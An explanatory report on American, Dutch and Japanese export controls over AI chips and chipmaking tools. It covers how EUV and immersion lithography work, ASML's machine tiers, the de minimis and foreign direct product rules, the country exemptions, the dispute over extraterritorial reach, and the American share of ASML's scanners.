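# Export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and the role of ASML and American components

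## Which machines make advanced chips, and who builds them?

Export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment require companies to get a government's permission before selling certain semiconductors, or the machines that make them, to certain foreign buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to keep China from buying, or learning to make, the processors that train and run the most capable AI systems. Much of the argument concerns ASML, a company based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands. It is the only manufacturer of the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and it also sells most of the next-best machines. The Netherlands and Japan, where several makers of chipmaking equipment are based, have their own export controls.

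### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that dominate the AI market. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, designs the Ascend line, China's best-known alternative. Both companies have foundries make their chips. A foundry manufactures chips under contract for other firms. Nvidia relies mostly on TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei did too until American rules cut it off, and it now depends on SMIC, China's largest foundry.

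The foundry builds chips in layers on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists the steps for a single layer. One machine deposits a film of material on the wafer, and another coats the film with light-sensitive photoresist. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist, and baking and developing fix the pattern. Reactive gases etch away the excess material. An implanter may fire ions into the silicon to tune its electrical properties, and a last step strips off the remaining resist. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take six months.

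A finished logic chip still lacks the memory an AI processor needs. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. A packaging plant mounts these stacks beside the logic chip on a shared base that wires them together. The package is then mounted on a board, which goes into a server. A large data centre holds many thousands of servers.

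Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that China's AI chip industry has three bottlenecks: logic fabrication, memory and packaging. They consider logic the hardest to replicate. All three stages use specialised equipment. Memory makers also use lithography, and ASML shipped its first machine for advanced packaging in 2025. But the finest lithography matters only for leading-edge logic and memory.

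### What sets the smallest feature

A lithography machine is, in the words of ASML's *Lithography principles*, "essentially a projection system". It shines light through or off a mask that carries the pattern, shrinks the image (usually fourfold) and prints it on a patch of wafer no larger than 26 by 33 millimetres. Then it moves the wafer and prints the next patch. How fine the pattern can be follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

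**smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture**

The pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of one line in a dense pattern. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the angle of the light, the design of the mask and the chemistry of the resist. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

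Immersion DUV, the older of the two techniques covered here, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and a layer of water between lens and wafer. Water bends light more strongly than air, which lets ASML reach an aperture of 1.35, while in air the aperture cannot exceed 1. At the limit of k1, the formula gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. ASML quotes 38 nanometres for its production machines, which implies a k1 of 0.27 and leaves little room for improvement at this wavelength and aperture.

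The remaining way to print smaller features was to shorten the wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength in immersion machines. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of only 0.33, a quarter of the immersion figure, so resolution improves by a smaller factor than wavelength does. ASML quotes a resolution of 13 nanometres, roughly a third of the immersion value, at a comfortable k1 of 0.32. The newest EUV machines raise the aperture to 0.55 and print features down to 8 nanometres, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* product page.

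Only one company makes these machines because the short wavelength of EUV light makes it hard to direct and produce. Almost every material absorbs the light, including glass and air, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, the largest mirrors in the newest machines are a metre across and smooth to within tens of picometres (trillionths of a metre). No ordinary lamp or laser produces enough EUV light. ASML's *Light & lasers* describes how the machine makes it instead. Droplets of molten tin fall through a chamber, where one laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Fedasiuk and Torres put the price of a machine at $150 million to $400 million.

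### Printing finer than one exposure allows

The formula limits how closely a machine can print lines in one exposure, but a chipmaker can use more than one. It can split a dense pattern across two masks, print and etch the first set of lines, then print the second set halfway between them, which reduces the half-pitch from 38 nanometres to 19. Another method, self-aligned double patterning, needs only one exposure for the lines themselves. The chipmaker prints temporary ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the ridges, leaving two lines of film for each ridge. Doing this twice divides the original pitch by four. Further exposures then cut the lines to length. Engineers call these methods multi-patterning, and they let an immersion machine make chips with much finer features than it could print in one exposure.

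The first drawback of making advanced chips without EUV is that it takes longer. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that without EUV the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. They estimate that a Chinese fab therefore spends one and a half to two times as many scanner hours on a wafer as TSMC does with EUV. This is their own rough calculation, but the Chinese fab certainly needs more scanner time.

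Alignment is a harder problem. Overlay error is the misplacement of one exposure relative to another. If lines 19 nanometres wide are meant to be 19 nanometres apart and the second exposure lands 1.6 nanometres off, the gaps alternate between 17.4 and 20.6 nanometres, which a circuit may tolerate. With an error of 4.6 nanometres, they alternate between 14.4 and 23.6, so every other gap is about a quarter narrower than intended. Overlay therefore matters at least as much as resolution to a fab that relies on multi-patterning.

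Every added step is also another chance to spoil the wafer. If a dozen layers each need one to three extra exposures, the chip goes through 12 to 36 more. If each extra exposure ruined one chip in a hundred, a rate chosen only for illustration, 12 would ruin about 11% of the chips and 36 about 30%. Real losses depend on the process. Trade-press estimates repeated by Fedasiuk and Torres put the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre process 40–50% above that of TSMC's, with as few as one good chip in five. Those figures do not come from SMIC, so they are best taken as a sign that the added cost and waste are large.

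Multi-patterning is an established technique. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips using only immersion machines, and switched to EUV because it was simpler and, at scale, cheaper.

### Why "7 nanometres" measures nothing

ASML sells the NXE:3400C, an EUV machine with a resolution of 13 nanometres, for the "7 and 5 nm nodes". ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* page lists a later model in the same family, with the same aperture, for "2 nm" logic. No machine with that aperture can print a line 2 nanometres wide in one exposure, but "2 nm" chips don't require lines that narrow.

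Chipmakers once named each generation of their process, or node, after a real length on the chip, such as the length of a transistor's gate. The names stopped matching those lengths in the late 1990s and now mark generations, each with more transistors in the same area than the last. In TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, the tightest wires were about 40 nanometres apart, centre to centre. An immersion machine can just achieve the resulting half-pitch of 20 nanometres by printing each such layer twice.

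American rules still define advanced-node chips partly by their nanometre labels, and logic chips at "16/14 nanometres" or below are controlled. Each company picks its own labels, so a "5 nm" chip from SMIC may not match a "5 nm" chip from TSMC in density, speed or cost.

### What ASML sells

ASML sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, 48 of them EUV and 279 DUV. The DUV total includes both immersion machines and "dry" ones, which have no water layer and print coarser features. *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits* (Roy, 2026) reports that EUV brought in 48% of system sales and immersion, the older technique, 42%. Dry machines brought in about 7%. System sales totaled €24.5 billion, so the average EUV machine sold for about €245 million, and immersion machines together brought in more than €10 billion. Customers in China accounted for 33% of ASML's system sales that year.

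ASML has no competitor in EUV machines and only one in immersion machines, Nikon of Japan. Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90%, a figure they take from another article. It is probably accurate only to the nearest ten percentage points.

ASML's EUV machines come in two families, the NXE with an aperture of 0.33 and the EXE with 0.55. Customers have so far used the EXE mostly for development, and ASML expects it to start supporting volume production in 2027. The immersion machines carry the letters NXT, and three groups of them recur in the export rules:

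- The NXT:1970i and its close relatives are the oldest of the three. ASML describes a sister model, in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*, as a tool for nodes below 20 nanometres with double and multiple patterning.
- The NXT:1980i series began in 2015 with the 1980Di, which became a workhorse of Chinese fabs, as Che (2023), in *Updated US export controls could cover ASML's workhorse machine*, reported. The later 1980Fi prints 330 wafers an hour, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page recommends it for layers just above the most sensitive ones, in advanced and mature chips alike.
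- The NXT:2000i and its successors are the most precise. ASML designed the 2000i to share work with EUV machines on the same chip, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* page.

The table compares two immersion machines with two EUV machines. ASML announced the oldest of the four in *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007). The overlay figure for the 1980Di comes from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* page.

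| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Smallest half-pitch | Implied k1 | Single-machine overlay | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XT:1900i (immersion, 2007) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36.5 nm | 0.26 | 4.6 nm | 131 |
| NXT:1980Di (immersion, 2015) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 38 nm | 0.27 | 1.6 nm | 275 |
| NXE:3400C (EUV, 2019) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | 0.32 | 1.4 nm | 170 |
| EXE:5000 (EUV, high aperture) | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | 0.33 | – | about 110 |

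The resolution of immersion machines has barely changed since 2007. But in the eight years between the two immersion machines in the table, ASML cut the overlay error by about two thirds and doubled the speed, the two things multi-patterning needs most. Resolution doesn't help regulators tell a newer immersion machine from an older one, so American and Dutch officials have written overlay into their rules.

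### The other toolmakers

Lithography is one step in the cycle, and other companies make the machines for the other steps. The House Select Committee on the CCP's inquiry into equipment sales to China, *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), focused on five firms: ASML, the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Applied Materials makes machines for deposition, etching and ion implantation. Lam Research specialises in etching and deposition. KLA builds the instruments that inspect wafers and measure the patterns on them. Tokyo Electron leads in machines that apply and develop photoresist, and also competes in etching and deposition. ASM International, a Dutch company that was not among the five, makes machines that deposit films one atomic layer at a time. It helped to found ASML in 1984 but is now separate from it.

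A Chinese fab without EUV needs more of these companies' equipment. Self-aligned patterning replaces exposures with extra films and etching, and every added exposure requires more measurement. China's workaround for the missing EUV machines therefore depends on equipment in which American firms are strong, and a control on lithography alone would not restrict that equipment.

### What a licence is, and why Washington chose chips and tools

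An export licence is a government's permission to export a particular item to a particular buyer. Officials publish lists of controlled goods, destinations and buyers. If a planned sale matches them, the exporter has to apply for a licence, and officials may approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, does this under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS often refuses. Some sales face a "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it.

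A licence requirement can amount to a ban or add little more than paperwork. The Dutch government has blocked every export of EUV machines to China since 2019. ASML's immersion machines also need a Dutch licence to leave the European Union, yet China remained one of the company's largest markets in 2025.

Chips are easier to control than AI's other ingredients because they are physical objects, while algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to stop at a border. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier AI takes thousands of them, and that they come from a concentrated supply chain. The paper is about verifying a treaty, but the same features make chips a good target for export controls. Controls on chipmaking tools then keep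 a country that cannot buy the chips from making its own. Far fewer companies sell these tools, which makes sales easier to monitor, and ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines.

Controlling exports of chipmaking tools has two drawbacks. An immersion machine that prints advanced chips can also print ordinary ones for cars and appliances, so regulators cannot tell from its specifications how a buyer will use it. When Washington tightened its controls in October 2023, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told analysts that the new rules would cover the 1980Di only in fabs that made advanced chips, which meant a handful of the company's Chinese customers, Che reported. The machines also last a long time. ASML says about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past thirty years are still in use, and a ban on new sales does not affect the installed base, meaning the machines customers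 already have. However, those machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and in China ASML's engineers often provide it.

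## How can American law reach a machine built in the Netherlands?

The United States claims authority over the export to China of a lithography machine built in the Netherlands if controlled American parts make up enough of the machine's value, or if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses American technology. But Washington mostly doesn't require an American licence for machines shipped from the Netherlands or Japan, and lets the Dutch or Japanese government decide.

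### Authority comes before licences

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an exporter must determine whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over an item and, if so, whether the particular shipment needs a licence. Items under BIS's authority are "subject to the EAR". Part 734 of the regulations defines which items these are, and exporters can ignore the rest of the EAR for an item that falls outside it. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence for every shipment. An American-made pencil, for example, is subject to the EAR, but its maker can send it to most of the world without a licence.

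The Export Administration Regulations in force in April 2026 cover everything located in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is now, and certain goods made abroad. A scanner assembled in Veldhoven can only belong to the last group, either because it contains American parts (under the de minimis rule) or because it or one of its parts was made using American technology (under a foreign direct product rule, or FDP rule).

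### Counting American parts

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. That threshold applies to most destinations, including China. For a few under the strictest American controls, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba, it is 10%. Manufacturers work out the share themselves:

**controlled American share = value of controlled American parts / value of the finished product**

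A manufacturer counts an American part only if the part would need a licence when shipped to the same destination on its own. A standard American power supply that anyone may send to China without a licence doesn't count, however much it costs. Manufacturers leave rules about particular customers out of this calculation, so a customer's presence on the Entity List doesn't change the result. The part's value is its market price where the machine is built, usually what the manufacturer paid for it. The machine's value is its market price where it is sold. American know-how and source code used to design the machine don't count.

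So the share can change while the machine stays the same. It rises when BIS adds a part to its control list, and falls when the manufacturer finds a supplier outside the United States or charges more for the machine.

BIS has dropped the threshold for some chipmaking tools. Its control list in effect has two tiers of advanced scanners. The top tier consists of EUV machines and the most precise immersion scanners, with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. Selected etching, deposition and other equipment faces the same rules as this tier. The second tier consists of immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres. ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors are in the top tier, and the NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nanometres, is in the second. The XT:1900i of 2007, at 4.6 nanometres, is in neither.

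The share of American content does not matter in these cases:

- Paragraph (a)(3) of § 734.4 applies to a middle-tier scanner that a customer will use to make advanced logic chips. Any controlled American content is enough, unless the country that first exported the scanner has put that type on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so the paragraph no longer affects machines from either country.
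- Paragraph (a)(8) applies to a top-tier tool bound for China that contains an American-made chip of a listed type. It has no effect if the exporter is exempt from the licence requirement.
- Paragraph (a)(9) applies to other chipmaking tools that contain such a chip, if they are going to certain fabs involved in advanced chips.

The rules in the last two paragraphs, and the FDP rules for equipment, apply to Macau and to more than twenty countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

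### Why one chip is enough

A toolmaker could try to escape these rules by replacing American chips with Taiwanese or German ones. The FDP rules for chipmaking equipment cover that case too, because they depend on how a chip was made, not where.

Suppose a Dutch scanner contains a small controller chip that a German company designed and a Taiwanese foundry produced. One of the foundry's etching machines came from Lam Research, which developed it with American technology. Under Part 734, the etching machine is a "direct product" of that technology and, because it is essential to the foundry's production, a "major component" of the plant. The scanner falls within the scope of the rule because it contains a chip made in that plant, even if ASML bought nothing from an American company and the chip cost €5 in a €60 million scanner.

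For this purpose, making a chip includes processing the wafer and assembling, testing and packaging the chip. A chip whose wafer was processed only on Japanese machines would still count if the factory tested it on equipment that was a direct product of the relevant American technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't expect toolmakers to trace every chip. When it introduced these rules in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), it concluded from its own assessments of supply-chain data that American tools, or tools derived from American technology, are so common in chip factories that exporters should presume any chip has passed through at least one. BIS therefore made the presence of a single chip in a listed tool a "red flag", a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before shipping. An exporter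 could in principle do so by showing that every chip came from a plant without such equipment, but few toolmakers are likely to manage it, given how many machines Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have sold around the world.

Part 734 now contains thirteen FDP rules, counting those for different groups on the Entity List separately. Only two of them, both about chipmaking tools, extend to products that merely contain something made in a plant with American-derived equipment.

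The equipment FDP rule, in § 734.9(k), covers top-tier tools that the exporter knows, or has reason to know, are going to China. It applies to every customer there, so it covers an NXT:2000i ordered by a Chinese fab that makes only chips for washing machines.

The Footnote 5 rule, in § 734.9(e)(3), covers a wider range of tools, including middle-tier scanners, but only for particular customers. It is named after a footnote that BIS attaches to certain companies on the Entity List because of their actual or potential role in advanced chipmaking. The rule applied only to those companies when BIS introduced it in December 2024. BIS has since extended it to unlisted companies at any facility in China that makes advanced logic chips or advanced DRAM, the working memory in computers.

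Each building normally counts as a separate facility, so a company could put its advanced production in one building and order equipment for the one next door. If a physical connection lets production run across both buildings, BIS treats it as another red flag. The agency then applies its restrictions on chipmaking end uses to both buildings unless the exporter can show that the receiving building does not make advanced chips.

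BIS also left a way for some listed fabs to keep making older chips. Under a licence exception, a supplier can ship less sensitive equipment to a fab whose Entity List entry allows it, if the supplier notifies the agency 45 days ahead. The supplier then reports the installation and confirms every year that the fab isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. When the exception took effect, one company qualified.

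Under a rule that BIS published in September 2025, Entity List restrictions also extend to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least half, and the Footnote 5 rule widens accordingly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended this rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. The rule has applied again since then unless the agency extended the suspension.

### The exempted countries

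The equipment FDP rule makes top-tier scanners subject to the EAR wherever they were built. The licence requirement is in another chapter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, which provides an exemption. An exporter needs no American licence under that chapter if it meets three conditions:

- It ships the tool from one of the countries on an official list, and is itself located there.
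- Neither its headquarters nor that of its ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under the arms embargo.
- The tool is subject to the EAR because of the equipment FDP rule or the matching rule for American-made chips in § 734.4(a)(8).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries. They include the Netherlands, Germany and every other European Union member except Cyprus and Malta, as well as Britain and Japan. The list omits South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, which all have large chip industries.

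A country can stay on the list of exempt countries without controlling the tool in question. BIS said it chose these countries because their governments belong to multilateral export-control arrangements and have the authority to control the equipment. If the Dutch government stopped requiring licences for immersion scanners, exporters in the Netherlands would keep the exemption until BIS amended the list. Countries not on the list can also qualify, but only if they put the same tools on their own control lists and review licence applications under the same policy as the United States.

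Under the third condition, the exemption applies only to tools that come under the EAR because of a chip. An ASML scanner with more than 25% controlled American content would also come under the EAR through the ordinary de minimis rule, and Part 742 contains no country exemption for that case. As the regulation is worded, ASML would need an American licence for such a scanner even when shipping it from Veldhoven.

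For the tools covered by the Footnote 5 rule, the licence conditions are in eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, from the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. As of July 2026, an exporter shipping from a country on the list needed no licence under this rule, provided its headquarters was not in China or a similarly restricted country. From elsewhere, the conditions vary:

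- From South Korea, which belongs to a wider group of American partners, an exporter needs a licence for a middle-tier scanner unless South Korea applies equivalent controls to it.
- From Singapore or Malaysia, even a company with its headquarters in the Netherlands or Japan needs a licence for a middle-tier scanner. A company based in a country not on the list needs one for a much longer list of tools.
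- Inside China, a Dutch-owned company needs a licence to transfer a middle-tier scanner from another user to one of the covered fabs.

The rules are less clear when a Dutch company sells a top-tier tool to a Chinese fab that is on the Entity List. Part 744 requires a licence to send a listed company "any item subject to the EAR", to the extent that the company's entry specifies. The exemption in Part 742 waives that part's own licence requirement but leaves the tool subject to the EAR. Read literally, the fab's entry could therefore still require an American licence. That reading fits poorly with BIS's 2024 statement that the Footnote 5 rule generally doesn't apply to shipments from the exempted countries. A company in this position would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

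### One scanner, two ports of departure

A hypothetical sale shows how the tests combine. ASML sells a top-tier immersion scanner for €60 million to a Chinese fab that is not on the Entity List. The scanner contains €9 million of controlled American parts, including an American-made chip of a listed type. It also contains many other chips from foundries that use American equipment.

Controlled American parts account for €9 million of the scanner's €60 million price, or 15%. That is below the 25% threshold for China, so the ordinary de minimis rule does not apply. It would apply if those parts were worth more than €15 million, or if the scanner sold for less than €36 million. It would also apply to a sale to Iran, where the threshold is 10%.

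The equipment FDP rule has no such threshold. The scanner is subject to the EAR because it is a top-tier tool, contains at least one chip from a plant with American-derived equipment, and is going to China. This is true whether it leaves from Rotterdam or from a warehouse in Singapore, but the licence requirement differs between the two.

| Test | ASML ships from the Netherlands | An ASML subsidiary ships from Singapore |
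|---|---|---|
| Ordinary de minimis rule (25%) | Not met, at 15% | Not met, at 15% |
| No-threshold rule for American-made chips, § 734.4(a)(8) | No effect, because the exporter is exempt | Met |
| Equipment FDP rule, § 734.9(k) | Met | Met |
| Subject to the EAR? | Yes | Yes |
| American licence under Part 742? | No | Yes, unless Singapore has equivalent controls |

In the Dutch case, ASML still needs a Dutch licence. In the Singaporean case, the subsidiary must apply to BIS, which generally presumes denial for Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips. A Chinese-owned trading company in Rotterdam would also need an American licence, because the exemption does not cover exporters with a Chinese parent.

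Suppose instead that the scanner is a middle-tier machine, like the NXT:1980Di, with the same price and the same American parts. The equipment FDP rule no longer applies, and § 734.4(a)(3) has no effect, because the Netherlands controls this type of scanner itself. If the buyer has a Footnote 5 mark on the Entity List, the Footnote 5 rule makes the scanner subject to the EAR from either port, but ASML needs an American licence only to ship from Singapore, not from the Netherlands. If the buyer is an unlisted fab that makes only older chips, none of the special rules applies. With 15% American content, the scanner is then outside the EAR, and BIS does not regulate its shipment from either port.

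### What Americans may do for a Chinese fab

BIS can also regulate people. A scanner with no American content would be outside the EAR, but an American who helped to deliver it might still need a licence. Part 744 applies this requirement to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States.

A US person needs a licence to authorise a shipment, carry out the delivery or service the equipment in these situations:

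- The item, of any kind, will help to develop or make chips at a Chinese-owned facility that produces advanced chips.
- The item is chipmaking equipment, material, software or technology of a listed category for a Chinese-owned chip factory, and the person doesn't know whether that factory makes advanced chips.
- The item is a top-tier tool, or its software or technology, bound for any customer in China.

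BIS generally presumes denial when such an application concerns a Chinese-owned company. Clerical work, such as preparing invoices, needs no licence. Servicing a top-tier tool that is not subject to the EAR also needs no licence if the facility makes no advanced chips.

The rule has a limited effect on ASML because it excludes individual Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in a partner country such as the Netherlands or Japan, unless Chinese interests own a majority of the company. An American engineer employed by ASML can therefore service a machine in China without a personal licence, though rules on the machine and its spare parts may still apply. The same engineer would need a licence if employed by a Chinese toolmaker or SMIC. The exclusion covers only individuals, so a subsidiary organised under American law cannot use it.

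The main effect is to deny Chinese companies American expertise. A Chinese toolmaker that removes every American part from its machines still can't freely employ an American to service them at an advanced fab.

### How the foreign direct product rule grew

The United States introduced the first FDP rule in 1959 to stop foreign recipients of American technology from sending products made with it to communist countries. The oldest of today's FDP rules, in § 734.9(b), is still narrow. It covers products made directly from American technology or software sensitive enough that the foreign recipient may have to promise in writing not to pass it on. The product must also be on the control list for national-security reasons and be going to a restricted country. Few ordinary commercial chips meet all these conditions.

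Huawei prompted the first big expansion. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, which cut it off from goods subject to the EAR. But TSMC made Huawei's processors in Taiwan with little controlled American content, so they were outside the EAR and TSMC kept shipping them. In May 2020 BIS wrote a new FDP rule for chips that Huawei had designed and foreign foundries made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that others had designed until August, when BIS extended the rule to almost any transaction in which Huawei takes part. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

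The Huawei rules established the idea that Washington could restrict what left a Taiwanese factory because the factory used American machines, and the later rules depend on it. BIS applied the same idea to whole countries in early 2022, when it wrote FDP rules for Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. It exempted exporters in partner countries that adopted similar controls, an exemption much like the later one for chipmaking tools.

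The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) added foreign direct product (FDP) rules for advanced computing chips and for supercomputers, and widened an existing one for companies on the Entity List. The Bureau (BIS) also put new licence requirements on chipmaking tools and restricted what US persons could do for Chinese fabs. But it wrote no FDP rule for the tools, so Applied Materials and Lam Research needed licences for sales that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still make under their own countries' laws, unless the ASML or Tokyo Electron machines exceeded the 25% threshold for controlled US content.

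A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the equipment controls, with most changes taking effect on 17 November 2023. The agency added tools to the list and extended the licence requirement from China to the whole group of arms-embargoed countries. It also removed the de minimis threshold for middle-tier scanners bound for advanced logic production. The Dutch government did not yet control those scanners, so the American rule covered them for almost ten months.

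BIS introduced both FDP rules for equipment in December 2024 because, it said, Chinese companies of concern had kept buying tools made outside the United States that depended on American technology or on chips made with it. The agency also changed its definition of advanced DRAM. Manufacturers could get around the old definition, a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, by packing memory cells more compactly or stacking them. The new definition uses the area of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre.

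In the same package, BIS clarified that it controls software keys, the codes that unlock or renew the use of software and equipment, in the same way as the products they unlock. If a machine's user is added to the Entity List after buying it, the supplier may need a licence to provide the next key, even though the machine was delivered lawfully. This gives the US government some influence over installed machines that run on renewable keys.

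BIS can move quickly. Its December 2024 rule took effect on 2 December, three days before its official publication, and the public had until the end of January to comment. BIS can use the same procedure to amend the list of exempted countries, which is in a supplement to the regulations. The MATCH Act would put legislative pressure on the exemption, but BIS can already narrow it.

### The dispute over extraterritorial reach

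Critics object in principle that a Dutch company selling a Dutch machine from Dutch territory should answer to Dutch law. A country may normally regulate what happens on its own soil and what its own citizens and companies do elsewhere. The equipment FDP rule relies on a component to connect the machine to the United States, and critics deny that this gives the United States jurisdiction over the machine anywhere in the world.

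European governments made this argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that the measure broke international law. A court in The Hague also took up the dispute after Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, cited the American ban in refusing to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union. The court held that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale under international law and ordered the company to deliver. President Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

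The US government now bases its case on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs BIS to restrict goods that could strengthen a foreign military to the detriment of American security. BIS reads the act as covering the products of American technology as well as the technology itself. On that reading, the December 2024 rules add little, because they extend existing restrictions on American tools to foreign-made tools that could not exist without American technology. BIS also points out that the rules apply only to certain tools, destinations and customers, and include an exemption for allied countries. The government's case also has a practical side, since if only American companies had to stop selling, their foreign rivals could take the orders and China would get the equipment anyway.

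The presumption about chips makes part of this reply harder to defend. If nearly every chip in the world has passed through an American tool, finding a chip in a scanner doesn't show whether the scanner relies heavily on American technology or hardly at all. In practice, Washington limits the rules by choosing which tools and buyers they cover and which countries are exempt. The case for the rules therefore rests mainly on American security interests, and much less on any particular machine's reliance on American technology. BIS can fairly answthat the industry does depend on American tools and that a country may set conditions on their use, but the seller of a tool doesn't usually gain a permanent say over everything its customers make with it.

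The exemption eases this dispute but does not settle it. The Dutch government decides about shipments from the Netherlands, while Washington maintains that top-tier machines bound for China are subject to the EAR. Neither government has to give up its legal position as long as both want roughly the same controls. Under Part 734, complying with the EAR does not release a company from foreign law, or the reverse, so a company facing conflicting orders is still bound by both. The European Union's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, chiefly on Cuba and Iran, but the EU has not added the EAR to the statute's list.

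China, which objects most strongly, condemned the December 2024 rules through its commerce ministry as interference in trade between China and other countries. But in October 2025 it announced a similar system. Foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if specified Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if their makers had used certain Chinese rare-earth technology. China suspended the measure a month later, during the trade truce in which the United States suspended its ownership rule. The episode weakens China's objection, but it also exposes a risk in the American position, because any country that supplies something indispensable can make the same claim.

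Whatever its standing in international law, the FDP rule works because most companies have too much to lose by ignoring it. In April 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle BIS's charges that it had sold Huawei more than seven million foreign-made drives in breach of the 2020 rule. BIS can also bar a company from receiving anything subject to the EAR. Such a ban could stop production at a toolmaker that relies on American components, so ASML's dependence on American suppliers matters as much as the text of the regulations.

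## How much of an ASML machine is American, and could ASML do without it?

There is no reliable public figure for the American share of an ASML machine. The evidence suggests that American parts make up less than a quarter of the price, even for an EUV machine. But one of them is the central part of the EUV light source, which ASML builds in San Diego and could not replace for years. The laser in an immersion machine usually comes from San Diego too, though a Japanese company sells a competing one.

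### Where the parts come from

ASML designs and assembles its machines but buys most of what goes into them. According to its 2025 annual report, bought-in parts and modules make up about 80% of the bill of materials and come from some 900 companies. ASML assembles most of its lithography machines in Veldhoven and usually ships new ones directly from there to the customer, according to its 2025 tax report. Some modules come from ASML's own plants abroad.

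The light source is the most important American part. In an immersion machine it is an argon fluoride laser, usually from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. The San Diego plant also builds the core of the EUV source, which consists of the generator that releases droplets of molten tin and the vessel in which they turn into plasma. According to PolicyRisk's *ASML Holding*, a short company profile, ASML keeps three more EUV sources there for development. The laser that strikes the droplets comes from Trumpf, a German engineering company.

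The optics are German as well. Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and also makes the collector that gathers the EUV light. ASML warns investors that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if Zeiss stopped production for long, but gives no such warning about any American supplier.

ASML's plant in Wilton, Connecticut, builds the modules that hold and move the mask, along with sensors that align the wafer. In Silicon Valley, ASML develops software that adjusts mask patterns for the distortions of printing, and instruments that use electron beams to look for defects. It acquired the software by buying Brion Technologies in 2007 and the instruments by buying Hermes Microvision, a Taiwanese company, in 2016. Chipmakers use both alongside the scanner, so the two add little to the scanner's own American content.

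About a fifth of ASML's staff work in the United States. ASML (2023) counted 6,182 full-time equivalents there in 2021 and 8,223 in 2023. In 2025 there were 8,317, and the country had 21% of the company's research and development staff, or roughly 3,500 people. The Dutch company pays for the American research and owns 95% of ASML's patents, while the American subsidiaries own 5%. This arrangement matters for tax but much less for export law, because technology developed in San Diego can stay under American rules whoever owns the patent.

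### How large is the American share?

Reuters reported in January 2020, without giving an exact figure, that a check of ASML's EUV machine had found its American content below 25%, the threshold in the ordinary de minimis rule for exports to China. American officials had wanted to stop a sale to a Chinese customer, so they had reason to hope for a higher number. In October 2022 ASML's management told investors that its machines contained limited American technology, again without giving a percentage, and that it could keep shipping everything except EUV to China from the Netherlands.

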